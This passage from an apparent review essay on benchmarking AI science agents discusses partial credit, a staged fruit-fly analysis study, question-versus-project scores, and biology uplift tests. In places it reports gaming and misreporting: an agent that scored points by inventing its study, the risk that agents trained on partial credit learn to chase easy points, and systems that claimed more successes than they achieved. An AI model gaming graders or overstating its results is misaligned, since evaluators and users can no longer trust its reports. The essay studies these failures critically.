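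### When partial credit is useful

If PRBench had reported only full success, six agents would have tied at 0%. Its overall scores range from 18% to 34%, and one model's scores differed by more than five points between two runs in different software. Developers need to see such differences long before their agents can finish a task.

A graded score can also detect differences in a small sample. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) compared two ways of giving agents the information in 15 papers. Agents did better with a structured package on eight papers, worse on two, and the same on five. A test that used the size of the differences gave a p-value of 0.028. The paper also reports 0.039 for the count of wins, but an exact two-sided test of eight wins against two losses gives 0.11. The count alone is therefore weak evidence, and most of the evidence for the structured package comes from the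 partial scores.

The same work calls easy steps, such as installing a model, "necessary but not discriminative", because most agents complete them whatever information they receive. Partial credit for these steps raises most agents' scores without distinguishing between the agents, and it makes them look closer to finishing the whole task than they are.

Partial credit can also serve as a reward in training. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) trains an agent called Faraday to recreate missing figures from 100 papers, and uses a judge's score against a list of requirements as the reward. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, so it would have nothing to reinforce if every attempt scored zero. However, an agent that learns from partial credit may also learn to collect the easy points, much as AstaBench's Faker scored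 39% by inventing its study. An agent trained this way therefore needs to be evaluated with a measure of success that the training doesn't use.

Reporting both measures takes little extra work once the grading is done. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, pairs a yes-or-no outcome with 3,128 checkpoints for partial credit. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a reproduction needs the yes-or-no outcome, while people who want to improve the agent can use the checkpoints.

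Stage scores are less reliable for finding the cause of a failure, because the biggest loss of points often comes in a later stage than the mistake itself. The missing factor of $i$ was a coding error, but it ruined the data. Similarly, PaperBenchX's low validation scores could mean that agents are bad at validation, or that they were validating a wrong model. PaperBenchX could separate these explanations by giving agents a correct model and correct simulation output, and scoring only the validation.

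## A fruit-fly analysis pipeline tested stage by stage and end to end

*FlyOpto D2D* (Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a neuroscience analysis with seven stages. The same agents did each stage alone, starting from correct inputs, and then did the whole analysis as one job. The researchers also replaced some of the intermediate results in the agents' finished programs with correct ones to see which stages had caused the failures.

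### From video to statistical test

The scientific question is whether changing the activity of certain neurons alters how fruit flies walk. Each of ten fly lines has a different small group of neurons that scientists can influence with light. In each video, about ten flies walk around a circular arena while a light goes on and off ten times. The agent has to find out whether the light changes how long the flies keep each foot on the ground, compared with a control group. There are four videos for each line and four for the controls, or 44 in all.

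| Stage | What the agent does | Standard for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | Finds every fly in every frame and keeps track of which is which | At least as accurate as Ctrax, an established tracking program |
| Registration | Finds the edge of the arena, converts pixels to millimetres and repairs gaps | Within small tolerances of the experts' result |
| Keypoint tracking | Trains a model to locate 21 points on a fly's body, including the leg tips | Error at most 1.5 times that of the experts' model |
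| Feature computation | Calculates 16 measures of movement from given equations | Within small tolerances of the experts' values |
| Walking classification | Trains a model to recognise when a fly is walking | At least 95% of the accuracy of the experts' classifier |
| Gait segmentation | Decides when each leg is on the ground | Agrees with the experts' method at least 95% as well as that method agrees with hand labels |
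| Statistical comparison | Tests whether the light changed the time on the ground | Every answer matches the experts' |

To pass a stage that processes individual videos, the agent must meet the standard on at least 95% of them. The last stage is stricter, because the agent must get all 60 yes-or-no answers right, one for each combination of ten fly lines, two walking speeds and three significance thresholds. An answer also counts as right if the agent's p-value is within 10% of the experts', so a borderline case doesn't fail a good analysis.

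Writing these tests exposed mistakes by the experts. When agents kept failing registration on certain videos, Horstmann and colleagues found that the coordinates in the reference answer were flipped. They also found a bug in the experts' code for angles, and errors in the feature definitions that had survived several rounds of peer review. After the corrections, the exact tolerances for passing had little effect on the verdicts. Doubling them left 92% of the verdicts on the agents' runs unchanged, and halving them left 88%.

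### Results for each stage

Four combinations of model and software attempted each stage test three times, with up to six hours per try. Claude Opus 4.6 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, GPT-5.4 ran in OpenAI's Codex, and both also ran in a third framework, Terminus-2.

The researchers ran only Claude Code and Codex on the full job, with a limit of 24 hours. Each agent had three runs with instructions for every stage, and the researchers scored the intermediate stages of these runs as well as the final answer. Each had another three runs with only the data and the final question. The table shows passes out of three, and its full-job columns cover the runs with instructions.

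| Stage | Claude Code, alone | Claude Code, full job | Codex, alone | Codex, full job | Terminus-2 with Opus, alone | Terminus-2 with GPT, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Registration | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Keypoint tracking | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Feature computation | 3 | – | 3 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Walking classification | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
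| Gait segmentation | 0 | – | 0 | – | 2 | 0 |
| Statistical comparison | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The dashes mark stages that the researchers couldn't score in the full job, because the agents' tracking was too poor to match their flies to the real ones.

GPT-5.4 passed the registration and keypoint tracking stages every time in Codex but never in Terminus-2, so its scores on these stages in one framework were poor predictors of its scores in the other.

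### Why failing the whole job proves little

No agent passed the final statistical test in any of the 12 full runs. This is consistent with the part scores, because agents never passed body tracking even as a separate task, and both the product rule and the weakest-part rule predict zero for a chain with a part that always fails.

The agents weren't close to passing, either. The body-tracking score is the expert program's error divided by the agent's, so a score of 1 is a pass. The best average was 0.044, which corresponds to an error more than twenty times the expert program's. Claude Code and Codex also failed gait segmentation on all six tries.

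Both rules assume that each stage has to meet its standard for the final answer to be right. This may be too strict, because a comparison of 40 samples with 40 others might still give the right answer despite some tracking errors. But the tracking was so bad that the assumption only has to be roughly true.

The final stage also has a partial score, the share of fly lines for which the agent got every answer right. Claude Code averaged 47% with or without the full instructions, and Codex averaged 30% with them and 23% without. These scores overstate the agents' progress, because they detected only one of 48 real effects across the 12 full runs. With four real effects among the ten lines in each run, a program that always answered "no effect" would score 60%, which is higher than any of the agents' averages.

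### Stages that got worse inside the full job

Better evidence against composition comes from registration, keypoint tracking and walking classification. Horstmann and colleagues scored these stages independently of the earlier ones, even in the full job. For example, they tested each keypoint model on a separate set of labelled images, so bad body tracking couldn't lower the model's score. Between them, Claude Code and Codex passed 16 of 18 tries at these three stages when given each stage alone, but only 5 of 18 in the full job. Any rule for combining the stage scores would therefore have used pass rates that were too high.

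The evidence of a drop is strongest for keypoint tracking, which fell from six passes out of six to one out of six. A difference that large would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. Registration fell from five passes to one, a difference that would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Walking classification fell from five to three, which could easily be chance. The 18 full-job results also come from only six runs, so one bad run could account for three of the failures.

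Three tries per stage give only a rough estimate for any single cell of the table. An agent that passes half the time has a one in eight chance of passing all three, and an agent that fails all three could still have a true pass rate of around 60%. The pooled comparison is much more informative than one agent's pass rate at one stage.

### Models in files that wouldn't load

Some of the loss came from incorrectly built files rather than poor fly analysis. In the six full runs with stage instructions, the agents submitted 12 trained models, one for keypoints and one for walking in each run. The evaluators couldn't run nearly half of these because they broke the rules for how the file should be built. This is an interface failure, in which one stage's output doesn't have the form the next program expects. Such basic formatting errors didn't occur in the stage tests, which used the same instructions.

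Based on the averages and spreads of the scores, roughly five of the 12 files were unusable. In Codex's full runs, two of the three keypoint models and two of the three walking classifiers must have scored exactly zero, which a working model can't do. One of Claude Code's classifiers almost certainly scored zero too.

If this count is right, every walking classifier that the evaluators could load passed, so the agents still knew how to train one and the drop in that stage came from packaging. It would also mean that a difference in inputs between the two tests didn't cause the drop. In the stage test, the agents received ready-made movement features to train the classifier on, while in the full job they had to calculate the features themselves, so this stage depended partly on their earlier work.

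Keypoint tracking did get worse in itself. Of the four keypoint models that seem to have loaded, only one passed.

A person could probably repair one of these files in a few minutes, so a researcher working alongside the agent might not consider the failure serious. For an agent working alone, it matters as much as a bad model, because the rest of the pipeline has nothing to use. Stage tests can catch interface failures if they run the agent's output, as these did. But an agent has much less to mix up when it submits one model than when it handles two models, a long script and nine numbered steps of instructions.

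### Less work on a longer job

The agents also used simpler methods in the full job than in the stage tests. Claude Code trained its keypoint models for fewer epochs (passes through the training images). Codex did not use data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images to make a model more robust, although it had in every stage test. The walking classifiers used only single frames, whereas every agent had calculated measures over several neighbouring frames in the stage tests.

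They had enough time. The table compares the time and written output for the full job with the sum of the averages for the seven stage tests. Output is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Agent | Seven stages alone | Full job with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 8.1 hours, 197,000 tokens written | 5.0 hours, 89,000 tokens written |
| Codex | 2.4 hours, 184,000 tokens written | 1.0 hour, 70,000 tokens written |

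Both agents wrote less than half as much for the whole analysis as for its parts, and they left most of their 24 hours unused. Writing somewhat less is reasonable, because an agent doing the whole analysis has to look at the data and set up its tools only once. But it also has to connect the stages, which the separate tests don't require.

Agents sometimes cut training short because they overestimated how long it had been running. Horstmann and colleagues found four such mistakes, in which the agents' estimates were between 13 and 42 times too high. In one case, an agent believed that a model had been training for 458 minutes when it had started 11 minutes earlier. The agent had mistaken total processor time, summed over many cores, for elapsed time. It stopped the training and restarted it with faster settings.

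Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the agents have trouble managing long tasks and finding instructions again in a long record of earlier work. This would fit the running-total experiment, where many models became less accurate as the conversation grew. But the agents may also have learned to stop once they had something that looked complete, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

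Giving every stage a fresh start within the same job could test the first explanation. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) proposes this as a general method for long tasks. A main agent hands each subtask to a subagent, a copy with its own record, so no single record gets very long. Claude Code and Codex can already do this, though people tend to use subagents to run tasks in parallel rather than to keep records short. If the fly agents did better this way, the length of the record would be the likely cause of their earlier mistakes, but if they still trained their models for too few epochs, the cause would be something else.

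### Replacing the agents' results with correct ones

Agents did worse work on registration and keypoint tracking in the full job. The last stage could have failed for the same reason, or because it received bad data. To separate the two causes, Horstmann and colleagues used correct-input substitution (papers call it an "oracle ablation"). They took the programs the agents had written in the full job, inserted correct results for some stages, and ran the rest of each program unchanged.

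| Condition | Claude Code, passes | Claude Code, lines correct | Codex, passes | Codex, lines correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full job, agent's own results throughout | 0 of 3 | 47% | 0 of 3 | 30% |
| Full job, correct body tracking | 0 of 3 | 53% | 0 of 3 | 33% |
| Full job, correct results for all earlier stages | 2 of 3 | 93% | 1 of 3 | 83% |
| Last stage done alone | 3 of 3 | 100% | 1 of 3 | 73% |

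The first two rows differ only in the body tracking, and correcting it barely changed the final answer, so bad tracking isn't the only reason for the failure. Tracking could still matter, because gait segmentation was also failing, and a pipeline with two failing stages still fails when only one is fixed.

The third row shows how the last stage performed with good data. Both agents got most of the lines right, so bad results from earlier stages explain most of the original failure. But three of the six programs made at least one mistake among the 60 answers.

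The third and fourth rows both use correct inputs and differ only in whether the agent wrote the code during the full job or for the stage alone. Claude Code passed twice with the code from the full job and three times with the code it wrote for the stage alone. Horstmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the full-job code was itself weaker, but the difference is one run. Codex passed once in each condition, so there is no sign that its last stage suffered from being part of a longer job.

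Correct tracking also let the researchers score two stages they couldn't score before. Feature computation passed in one of six runs, compared with six of six when tested alone, and gait segmentation again passed in none. Both stages may have done badly because some of their inputs were still uncorrected. Feature computation depends on the agent's own registration, and gait segmentation depends on the agent's own keypoints and walking labels.

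To find out how much each of the six earlier stages matters, the researchers would have to correct the other five. For example, if tracking, registration, keypoints, features and walking labels were all correct, a failure would point to gait segmentation. There are 64 possible combinations of corrected and uncorrected stages, and the study covers three. Running more would take fairly little work, because the agents wouldn't need to redo the job.

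A finished program can't adapt to better data, however. If Claude Code had seen correct tracking while it worked, it might have noticed and fixed problems in its later stages. The alternative is to give the model the correct result before it starts the next stage. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) does this for a model that answers questions from conflicting documents. Before answering, the model receives correct notes on each document, a correct label for the type of conflict, or both. This kind of test measures what the model can do with good inputs, while the fly study measures how good the code it had already written is.

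Correct inputs don't always help. *Beyond Localization* (2026) gave three code-repair systems the exact location of each bug. All three improved, but they still fixed only 39% to 43% of the bugs, and they failed to fix some that they had fixed without it. A system's prompts and later steps may suit its own rough guesses better than a precise answer, or the second run may have been unlucky. Reporting only the overall gain would hide the cases that got worse.

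The substitution may also slightly inflate scores on the last stage. The reference answers come from the experts' own pipeline, so starting from the experts' intermediate results makes those answers easier to match. Another competent team might process the videos differently and reach different answers in a few borderline cases. Horstmann and colleagues mention agreement between scientists as a possible standard but didn't measure it. Such borderline differences can't explain why the agents missed 47 of 48 effects, but they would matter for an agent that got 57 of the 60 answers right.

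### Working without a list of stages

When the prompt gave only the final question, the agents had to divide the work into stages themselves, and they used fewer stages than the experts. Every run included body tracking and the statistical test, but the agents merged the stages in between or replaced them with simpler, less accurate methods. The run that merged the most stages got only one of the ten lines right. Other runs followed the experts' stages closely but still failed because they used a poor shortcut for an important stage.

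Agents with the full instructions did no better on the final answer, so Horstmann and colleagues conclude that the hard part was carrying out the stages, not working out what they were. That is plausible, but this comparison is only weak evidence for it. Neither group of runs did better than always answering "no effect", and when performance is that low, a list of stages could improve the work substantially without changing the final score.

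The agents often looked at pictures of their intermediate results, as scientists do, but this rarely helped. In one run, Codex had to rotate each image so that the fly pointed upwards, but a bug left the flies crooked. Codex noticed the poor alignment in one image but wrongly concluded that the wings were distorting its measurement. It changed how it detected the body, looked at a second image that was no better, called the result acceptable and trained its model. In another run, Claude Code correctly suspected that its keypoint model was confusing heads and tails, but misread both of the images it made to check this.

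In every task where agents looked at images, more checks failed than led to an improvement. Sometimes the agent missed a visible problem, sometimes it saw the problem but explained it away, and sometimes the image didn't contain the information it needed.

The agents misread images, which helps explain why body tracking failed even as a separate task. They had no correct answers to compare their tracking with, so they had to judge it themselves. In eight runs, the agent made several versions of its tracker. In six of those, it didn't submit the best one, and in four it submitted one worse than its first. For keypoint tracking, the agents had labelled images and a target for the error. Every agent that made several versions of its keypoint tracker improved on its first, and 9 of 11 submitted their best.

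A clear measure of success makes a stage easier to test, but it also makes the stage easier for the agent. In an early version of the keypoint test, the prompt gave no target and the agents' models tended to be poor. After the researchers added the measure and the pass mark, the agents began checking their progress against them. Stage tests with clear targets could therefore overestimate how well an agent would do in a real project, where nobody has worked out the targets.

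The full job also let agents show a skill that the stage tests leave out, which is working on one part of the pipeline while a long program runs for another. Claude Code did this in all six of its full runs, but Codex waited for each program to finish.

### Newer models and cleaner comparisons

OpenAI and Anthropic have released several stronger models since GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, so the pass rates are probably out of date. The tasks also come from a single pipeline. Horstmann and colleagues expect similar results for other work that needs high precision, large datasets and visual checks, but they haven't tested this. They published the data and the code for the tests, so other researchers can repeat the study with newer models.

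The closest comparison that uses newer models is *ResearchFlow-Eval*, which includes GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. Its one task is to build and test a method for predicting movement from brain recordings when the electrodes pick up different neurons from day to day. The advantage of doing the stages separately, mentioned earlier, appeared in every run of the general-purpose agents and with both AI judges, so it persisted with newer models.

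Avoiding earlier mistakes may not be the only reason for the gain. An agent doing one stage separately also has a shorter job and is given the published paper's plan. The fly study suggests that the shorter job may account for some of the gain, since registration and keypoint tracking got worse in the full job even though earlier mistakes couldn't affect their scores.

Like the fly agents, the systems in *ResearchFlow-Eval* were poor judges of their own work. The project required them to establish ten claims, each with a fixed criterion. In the first set of runs, some systems reported success on as many as eight claims, but none met the criteria for more than four. Systems that retried a failed claim rarely succeeded.

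*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of a longer job. Its benchmark can join several unrelated tasks into one large job. No task uses another's results, so mistakes can't spread between them, and the agent gets no extra help when it does a task alone. If it passes each task less often in the combined job, the cause must be the extra work of switching between tasks, keeping track of them and checking them all. Applying this to the fly stages would mean giving an agent all seven at once, each with correct inputs, and comparing its pass rates with those from the separate tests.

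## Scientific Discovery Evaluation: question scores against project results

The stage tests in the fly study came directly from the pipeline, whereas a stand-alone benchmark is based on a guess that its questions matter for the job. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) checked that guess in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* by testing the same models on both questions and research projects. Their benchmark, the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, has 1,125 questions and eight projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics.

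### From projects to questions

Experts in each field listed about ten pieces of reasoning that kept coming up in their own current and past projects. Song and colleagues call these scenarios, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction or working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum. The experts then wrote questions for each scenario or generated them from public datasets, and a panel reviewed every question. The 43 scenarios have between 5 and 140 questions each. Most questions have multiple-choice or short answers that a program can mark.

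The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* reports that GPT-5 had the highest average score across the scenarios, 66%. But it scored 85% on planning chemical syntheses and 23% on NMR, so the average is a poor predictor of its success on any one project. Song and colleagues therefore name the three scenarios that matter most for each of the eight projects, and none of these lists includes NMR.

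Some projects are only loosely related to the scenarios linked to them. For the protein design project, the three scenarios are where in a cell a protein ends up, how to deliver gene-editing tools into cells, and which molecules have similar properties. None of them covers how a mutation changes a protein, which is what the project is about. Unlike the parts that Liu and colleagues chose for ResearchBench, these scenarios aren't close to a sufficient decomposition, so a model could answer every question correctly and still make no progress on the project.

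### How a model works on a project

Each project is a search for good candidates, such as molecules or equations. The model receives some existing candidates with their scores and proposes new ones by changing one, combining two or creating one from scratch. Each proposal gets a score from a simulator or a table of past measurements. A selection rule usually keeps the best, and the model starts the next round from those.

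In one project, the model searches for the transition-metal complex with the highest polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts the complex's electron cloud. Each complex is a palladium atom with four molecules or ions, called ligands, attached to it. The model chooses the ligands from a list of 50, which allows 1.37 million different complexes. The first prompt contains the 50 ligands and 20 random complexes with their polarisabilities. The model proposes ten complexes, software calculates their properties, and the next prompt includes every result so far. This repeats for 20 rounds, for a total of 200 proposals.

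### Where the two levels agree

Song and colleagues report that the top models did well on questions about algebra, gene manipulation and molecular properties, and also on the matching projects.

In symbolic regression, the model looks for the equation that describes a moving system, such as an oscillator. It writes the form of the equation, and ordinary software fits the constants. When tested outside the range of the data used for fitting, equations from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 were within 10% of every test value for 52% of the systems, compared with 3% for PySR, a widely used program for this task. However, R1's average error outside that range was about twice PySR's, so a few of R1's equations must have been far off.

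In the gene project, the model looks for genes whose disruption changes the production of interferon-gamma, an immune signalling protein. It picks 128 genes in each of five rounds, out of more than 18,000. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found 83, R1 found 74, and GPT-5-chat, a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering, found 50.

Results for the Ising model were poor on both the questions and the project. In the project, 12 tiny magnets can each point up or down, and every pair interacts with a random strength that is hidden from the language model. The language model has to find the arrangement with the lowest energy. The models did badly on the related physics questions, and GPT-5 reached an energy of only −13.16 in the project, although R1 found the lowest possible energy, −19.98.

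The agreement is weakest for molecule optimisation, where the model designs drug-like molecules for three objectives. Song and colleagues report that the older GPT-4o found good molecules faster than GPT-5 for all three, although GPT-4o averaged only 49% on the questions. GPT-5 repeated itself more often. It also had to run at a more random setting than the other models, which may account for some of the difference.

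### Low scores and the best of 1.37 million complexes

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and R1 each found the most polarisable complex in all five of their runs, within about 100 proposals. Yet on the ten questions about the properties of metal complexes, these three models and Grok 4 gave a combined 10 correct answers out of 40, according to The Decoder's description of a chart.

The project needs just one excellent proposal, and a bad one only uses up part of the budget, so the best-of-many-tries rule applies. But the success rate per try can't be too low. A run of 100 random proposals would include the best of the 1.37 million complexes about once in 13,700 runs. For a 95% chance of finding it in 100 independent tries, each proposal needs about a 3% chance of being the best complex. The rule doesn't explain how models with such poor question scores got near that rate.

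One reason may be that the questions tested the wrong knowledge. They covered things like a metal's oxidation state, which is the same in every complex in the project. The simulator also calculates the polarisability, so the model never has to predict it. The poor scores come from only 18 of the 76 questions linked to the project. The top models did well on the other 58, which are about general molecular properties.

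The search is also probably easier than its size suggests. *Generative Design of Functional Metal Complexes* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, mentions the rule of thumb that larger, more diffuse electron clouds raise polarisability. If each ligand added a fixed amount, the best complex would use only the most polarisable ligands, with at least one neutral and one charged because the total charge is limited. A model that could pick out the top two of each kind would then have only 58 complexes left to try. The 20 starting complexes would help it pick them out, since they would typically include about 40 of the 50 ligands. Real ligands don't add up so neatly, but a rough version of this pattern would be enough to make the search manageable.

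GPT-5-chat had the lowest question average of the four models and didn't find the best complex in any of its five runs. The question scores may therefore have given some indication of which model would fail, even though they badly underestimated the others. But GPT-5-chat was also the only model that didn't reason before answering, and that alone might explain its failure.

### High scores and unfinished routes

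In retrosynthesis, a chemist works backwards from a target molecule, one reaction at a time, to ingredients that are for sale. A typical question shows a molecule and four possible backward steps, and asks which would be a poor choice. GPT-5 got 85% of these questions right.

The project requires whole routes to 100 difficult target molecules, with up to 100 model calls per target. Every molecule in a route has to be chemically valid, every reaction has to match a database of known reactions, and the starting ingredients have to be available to buy.

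| Model | Average on all questions | Targets solved, out of 100 | Share of steps that were valid | Valid steps per attempted route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 60 | 37% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 53 | 29% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 53 | 32% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5-chat | 49% | 49 | 35% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60% | 42 | 32% | 1.0 |

The language models solved about half the targets, while the best specialised program solved 83. GPT-4o solved the most of any language model, despite having the lowest question average. Its lead over GPT-5 was only seven targets in a single run, which could easily be chance, and GPT-5 again had to use a more random setting. GPT-4o's 18-target lead over R1 is harder to attribute to chance.

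GPT-5 and Claude wrote longer routes than GPT-4o, but all five models averaged only about one valid step per attempt. Roughly half or more of each model's steps used a reaction that wasn't in the database. In about a third of the steps, the model tried to break down a molecule that wasn't on its current list. GPT-5 also wrote invalid text codes for molecules more often than GPT-4o. Song and colleagues attribute this to the format of the route and say GPT-5 isn't necessarily worse at writing such codes in general.

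The multiple-choice questions can't reveal these problems because they supply the reactions and don't require the model to keep a list up to date. As with the fly agents' unusable files, many of the failures seem to come from mistakes in carrying out the task rather than from ignorance of the subject.

### Search tasks and chain tasks

Finding a metal complex takes only one good proposal, whereas every step of a synthesis route has to be valid. That would explain why the metal complex project succeeded with low part scores and the synthesis project had much weaker results even though its part scores were high.

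But the retrosynthesis project also allows many tries. If each step is valid with probability $v$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at an $n$-step route has only valid steps is

$$1-(1-v^n)^k.$$

The table uses $v=1/3$, which is close to what the models achieved.

| Steps in the route | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 34% |
| 8 | 0.02% | 1.5% |

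Many tries can make up for unreliable steps in a short chain, but not in a long one.

An invalid step does less harm in the actual project than in this formula, because the software keeps the valid steps of a route and the model continues from there. If the model had ten independent tries at each step, it would get a valid one 98% of the time and complete an eight-step route 87% of the time. The chance of an invalid step somewhere along the route explains why a good score on single steps is too optimistic, but it can't fully explain why the models solved only 42% to 60% of the targets within 100 calls. Some steps may be valid but lead to ingredients that nobody sells, and some targets may be too hard for a model however often it tries.

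The Ising model is a problem for the other half of this interpretation. It is also a search task, with only 4,096 possible arrangements. At least two of these have the lowest energy, because flipping every magnet leaves the energy unchanged. GPT-5 found none of them in up to 160 proposals, although it had found the best of 1.37 million complexes.

The results likely differ because the model can work out more in advance in one project than in the other. Knowledge of chemistry gives it a good idea of which ligands to try, and it can learn something from the results for one complex about others that share its ligands. In the Ising project, the interactions are random and hidden, so general knowledge of physics doesn't help, and the effect of turning one magnet depends on all the others. Many tries are useful only if the model has some guide to better candidates. Still, Song and colleagues tested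 only one set of random interactions, so GPT-5 may have been unlucky.

### Guidance or serendipity

Song and colleagues explain the metal-complex result differently. They argue that a model doesn't need to know exactly how structure determines a property, as long as it can tell which changes are improvements and explore widely enough for "serendipitous" finds. The first part of this explanation fits the evidence well. It is also compatible with the best-of-many rule, since being able to tell which changes are improvements raises the chance that each proposal succeeds. Serendipity fits less well, because three models found the single best complex in 15 out of 15 runs, which is too consistent for lucky finds.

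The paper also claims that outstanding results on a project require at least proficiency in every scenario the project draws on. This claim is close to the weakest-part rule. The paper's own metal-complex project contradicts the claim, unless the scenarios linked to that project weren't really parts of it.

Giving a model false results directly tests whether it uses feedback. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, did this on the same interferon-gamma data, with the same five rounds of 128 genes. They shuffled the results so that each gene appeared with another gene's outcome. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 78.8 relevant genes with the true results and 79.4 with the shuffled ones. It was choosing genes from what it already knew and ignoring the experiments. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper on automated laboratories,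 responds to this finding by passing results through a separate statistical model, so that researchers can measure how the results affect the next choice.

If the newer models in the gene project behave the same way, the project is more like a knowledge test with 640 answers than a cycle of experiments. That could explain why its results agree with the question scores. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may learn more from experimental results.

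Some evidence suggests that feedback helps models search for metal complexes. Lu and colleagues searched the same 1.37 million complexes for a different property, the gap between the highest filled and lowest empty electron levels. OpenAI's o1-preview did better when the prompt kept all earlier results than when it kept only the best 20. With the full record, it found 8 of the 20 best complexes in 200 proposals. But o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both found complexes among the best 32 within 400 proposals even when the prompt showed the same 20 starting complexes every time. Prior knowledge and a few examples were therefore enough to find some of the best complexes without feedback. Shuffling the polarisabilities would show how much the newer project's results also depend on prior knowledge and examples.

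Some of that prior knowledge could be knowledge of the answers. The complexes and their properties have been public since February 2024. Lu and colleagues point out that this was too late for the training data of the OpenAI models they tested, but the newer models in the Scientific Discovery Evaluation could have been trained on them. Lu and colleagues' paper also names a ligand that gives high polarisability. A model is unlikely to have memorised 1.37 million values, but it wouldn't need to if it had read which ligands work.

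### What specialised methods achieve

If a simple program with no scientific knowledge does as well as a language model on a project, the project doesn't require the knowledge that the questions test, so there is little reason to expect question scores to predict the result. The table compares the language models with the best specialised method for each project. For molecule optimisation, it shows only one of the three objectives, activity against the enzyme JNK3.

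| Project and measure | GPT-5 | Best language model | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression, accurate equations outside the fitted range | 52% | 52% | 3% |
| Crystal design, stable, unique and new structures | 55% | 55% | 3% |
| Protein design, average best score | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Molecule optimisation, speed score for JNK3 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Gene project, relevant genes found | 83 | 83 | 98 |
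| Ising model, lowest energy | −13.16 | −19.98 | −19.98 |
| Retrosynthesis, targets solved | 53 | 60 | 83 |
| Metal complexes, runs that found the best | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | – |

The language models' large leads are partly due to how the comparisons were set up. In crystal design, the language models modified crystals from a pool of 5,000 known stable ones, while the specialised programs generated structures without such examples to edit. In protein design, the language models were compared with a basic evolutionary search that made random changes, and most of their advantage came from one artificial test.

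The 98 in the gene project comes from Gupta and colleagues, so comparing GPT-5's 83 with it means comparing results from different papers. Their program was a linear bandit, which predicts each gene's effect from a numerical description and balances promising genes against uncertain ones. It found only 72 with descriptions from one small language model and 74 with descriptions from another. Random choice found 26. GPT-5's result is therefore much better than chance, but about what a good statistical method achieves.

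In Lu and colleagues' search for metal complexes with large energy gaps, neither random choice nor a genetic algorithm, which swaps and replaces ligands at random, found any of the best 200 complexes in 200 proposals. This suggests that the language models contribute something beyond random search, though 200 proposals is few for a genetic algorithm. Song and colleagues' detailed results for metal complexes give no comparable figure for polarisability. A fairer comparison would be with a program that estimates each ligand's contribution from the results so far and then combines the best ligands. If polarisability is nearly additive, such a program might do as well as GPT-5.

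### Eight projects and a handful of models

With eight projects, a correlation between question and project scores would have to exceed about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The project scores are also in different units, and some are based on very little data, such as one retrosynthesis run per model. Song and colleagues conclude only that question scores partly predict project results, and the data can support little more than that.

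The average question score was a poor way to choose a model for a project. GPT-5 came first on the questions but was the clear leader only in crystal design. R1 came sixth of eleven on the questions but led in protein design and on the Ising model, and was first or joint first in accuracy on symbolic regression. Some of these margins are small, and the top six question averages are within six points of each other.

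Most projects tested only four models, all with the same general search method and style of prompt. Song and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest trying others. The limit matters when comparing question scores with project results, because the software around the model handles much of a project. In symbolic regression it fits the constants, and in retrosynthesis it looks for a similar known reaction when the model proposes an unknown one. With weaker software, a model might do much worse on a project even though its question scores stayed the same.

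The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the solve rates are probably out of date. Newer models may be much better at keeping track of a long route, which would shrink the gap between scores on the retrosynthesis questions and results on the project.

Success in the metal-complex project also means only finding a complex with a high polarisability in a fast, approximate simulation. Other researchers had already calculated all 1.37 million values, so Song and colleagues knew which complex was best. A chemist would still have to make the complex, check whether it is stable and measure its polarisability. Neither the questions nor the project tests whether a model can help with those steps.

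## Written biology tests and a trial in a real laboratory

The projects in the Scientific Discovery Evaluation ran on simulators and existing data. In a laboratory, someone also has to handle the equipment and keep cells alive for weeks, and an AI model can usually only advise that person. Developers and governments want to know how much this advice helps, mainly because it could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. To measure this, they have mostly relied on stand-alone benchmarks of biology questions. A 2025 trial tested whether people who could consult AI models did better in a laboratory.

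### What the written tests measure

The Virology Capabilities Test is a widely used benchmark. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* says that each question presents an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover practical knowledge that is hard to find online. Another benchmark, LAB-Bench, includes tasks on reading figures and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, according to *ABC-Bench* (2026). Both benchmarks score answers without anyone carrying out the advice.

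Models now do extremely well on these tests. Luca Righetti, who helped run the 2025 trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. In April 2026, an unreleased model scored above every human expert on written tests from SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* later found that GPT-5.6 Sol beat all previously tested models on three of four knowledge benchmarks.

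In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. These results might suggest that AI would also help novices a great deal in a laboratory.

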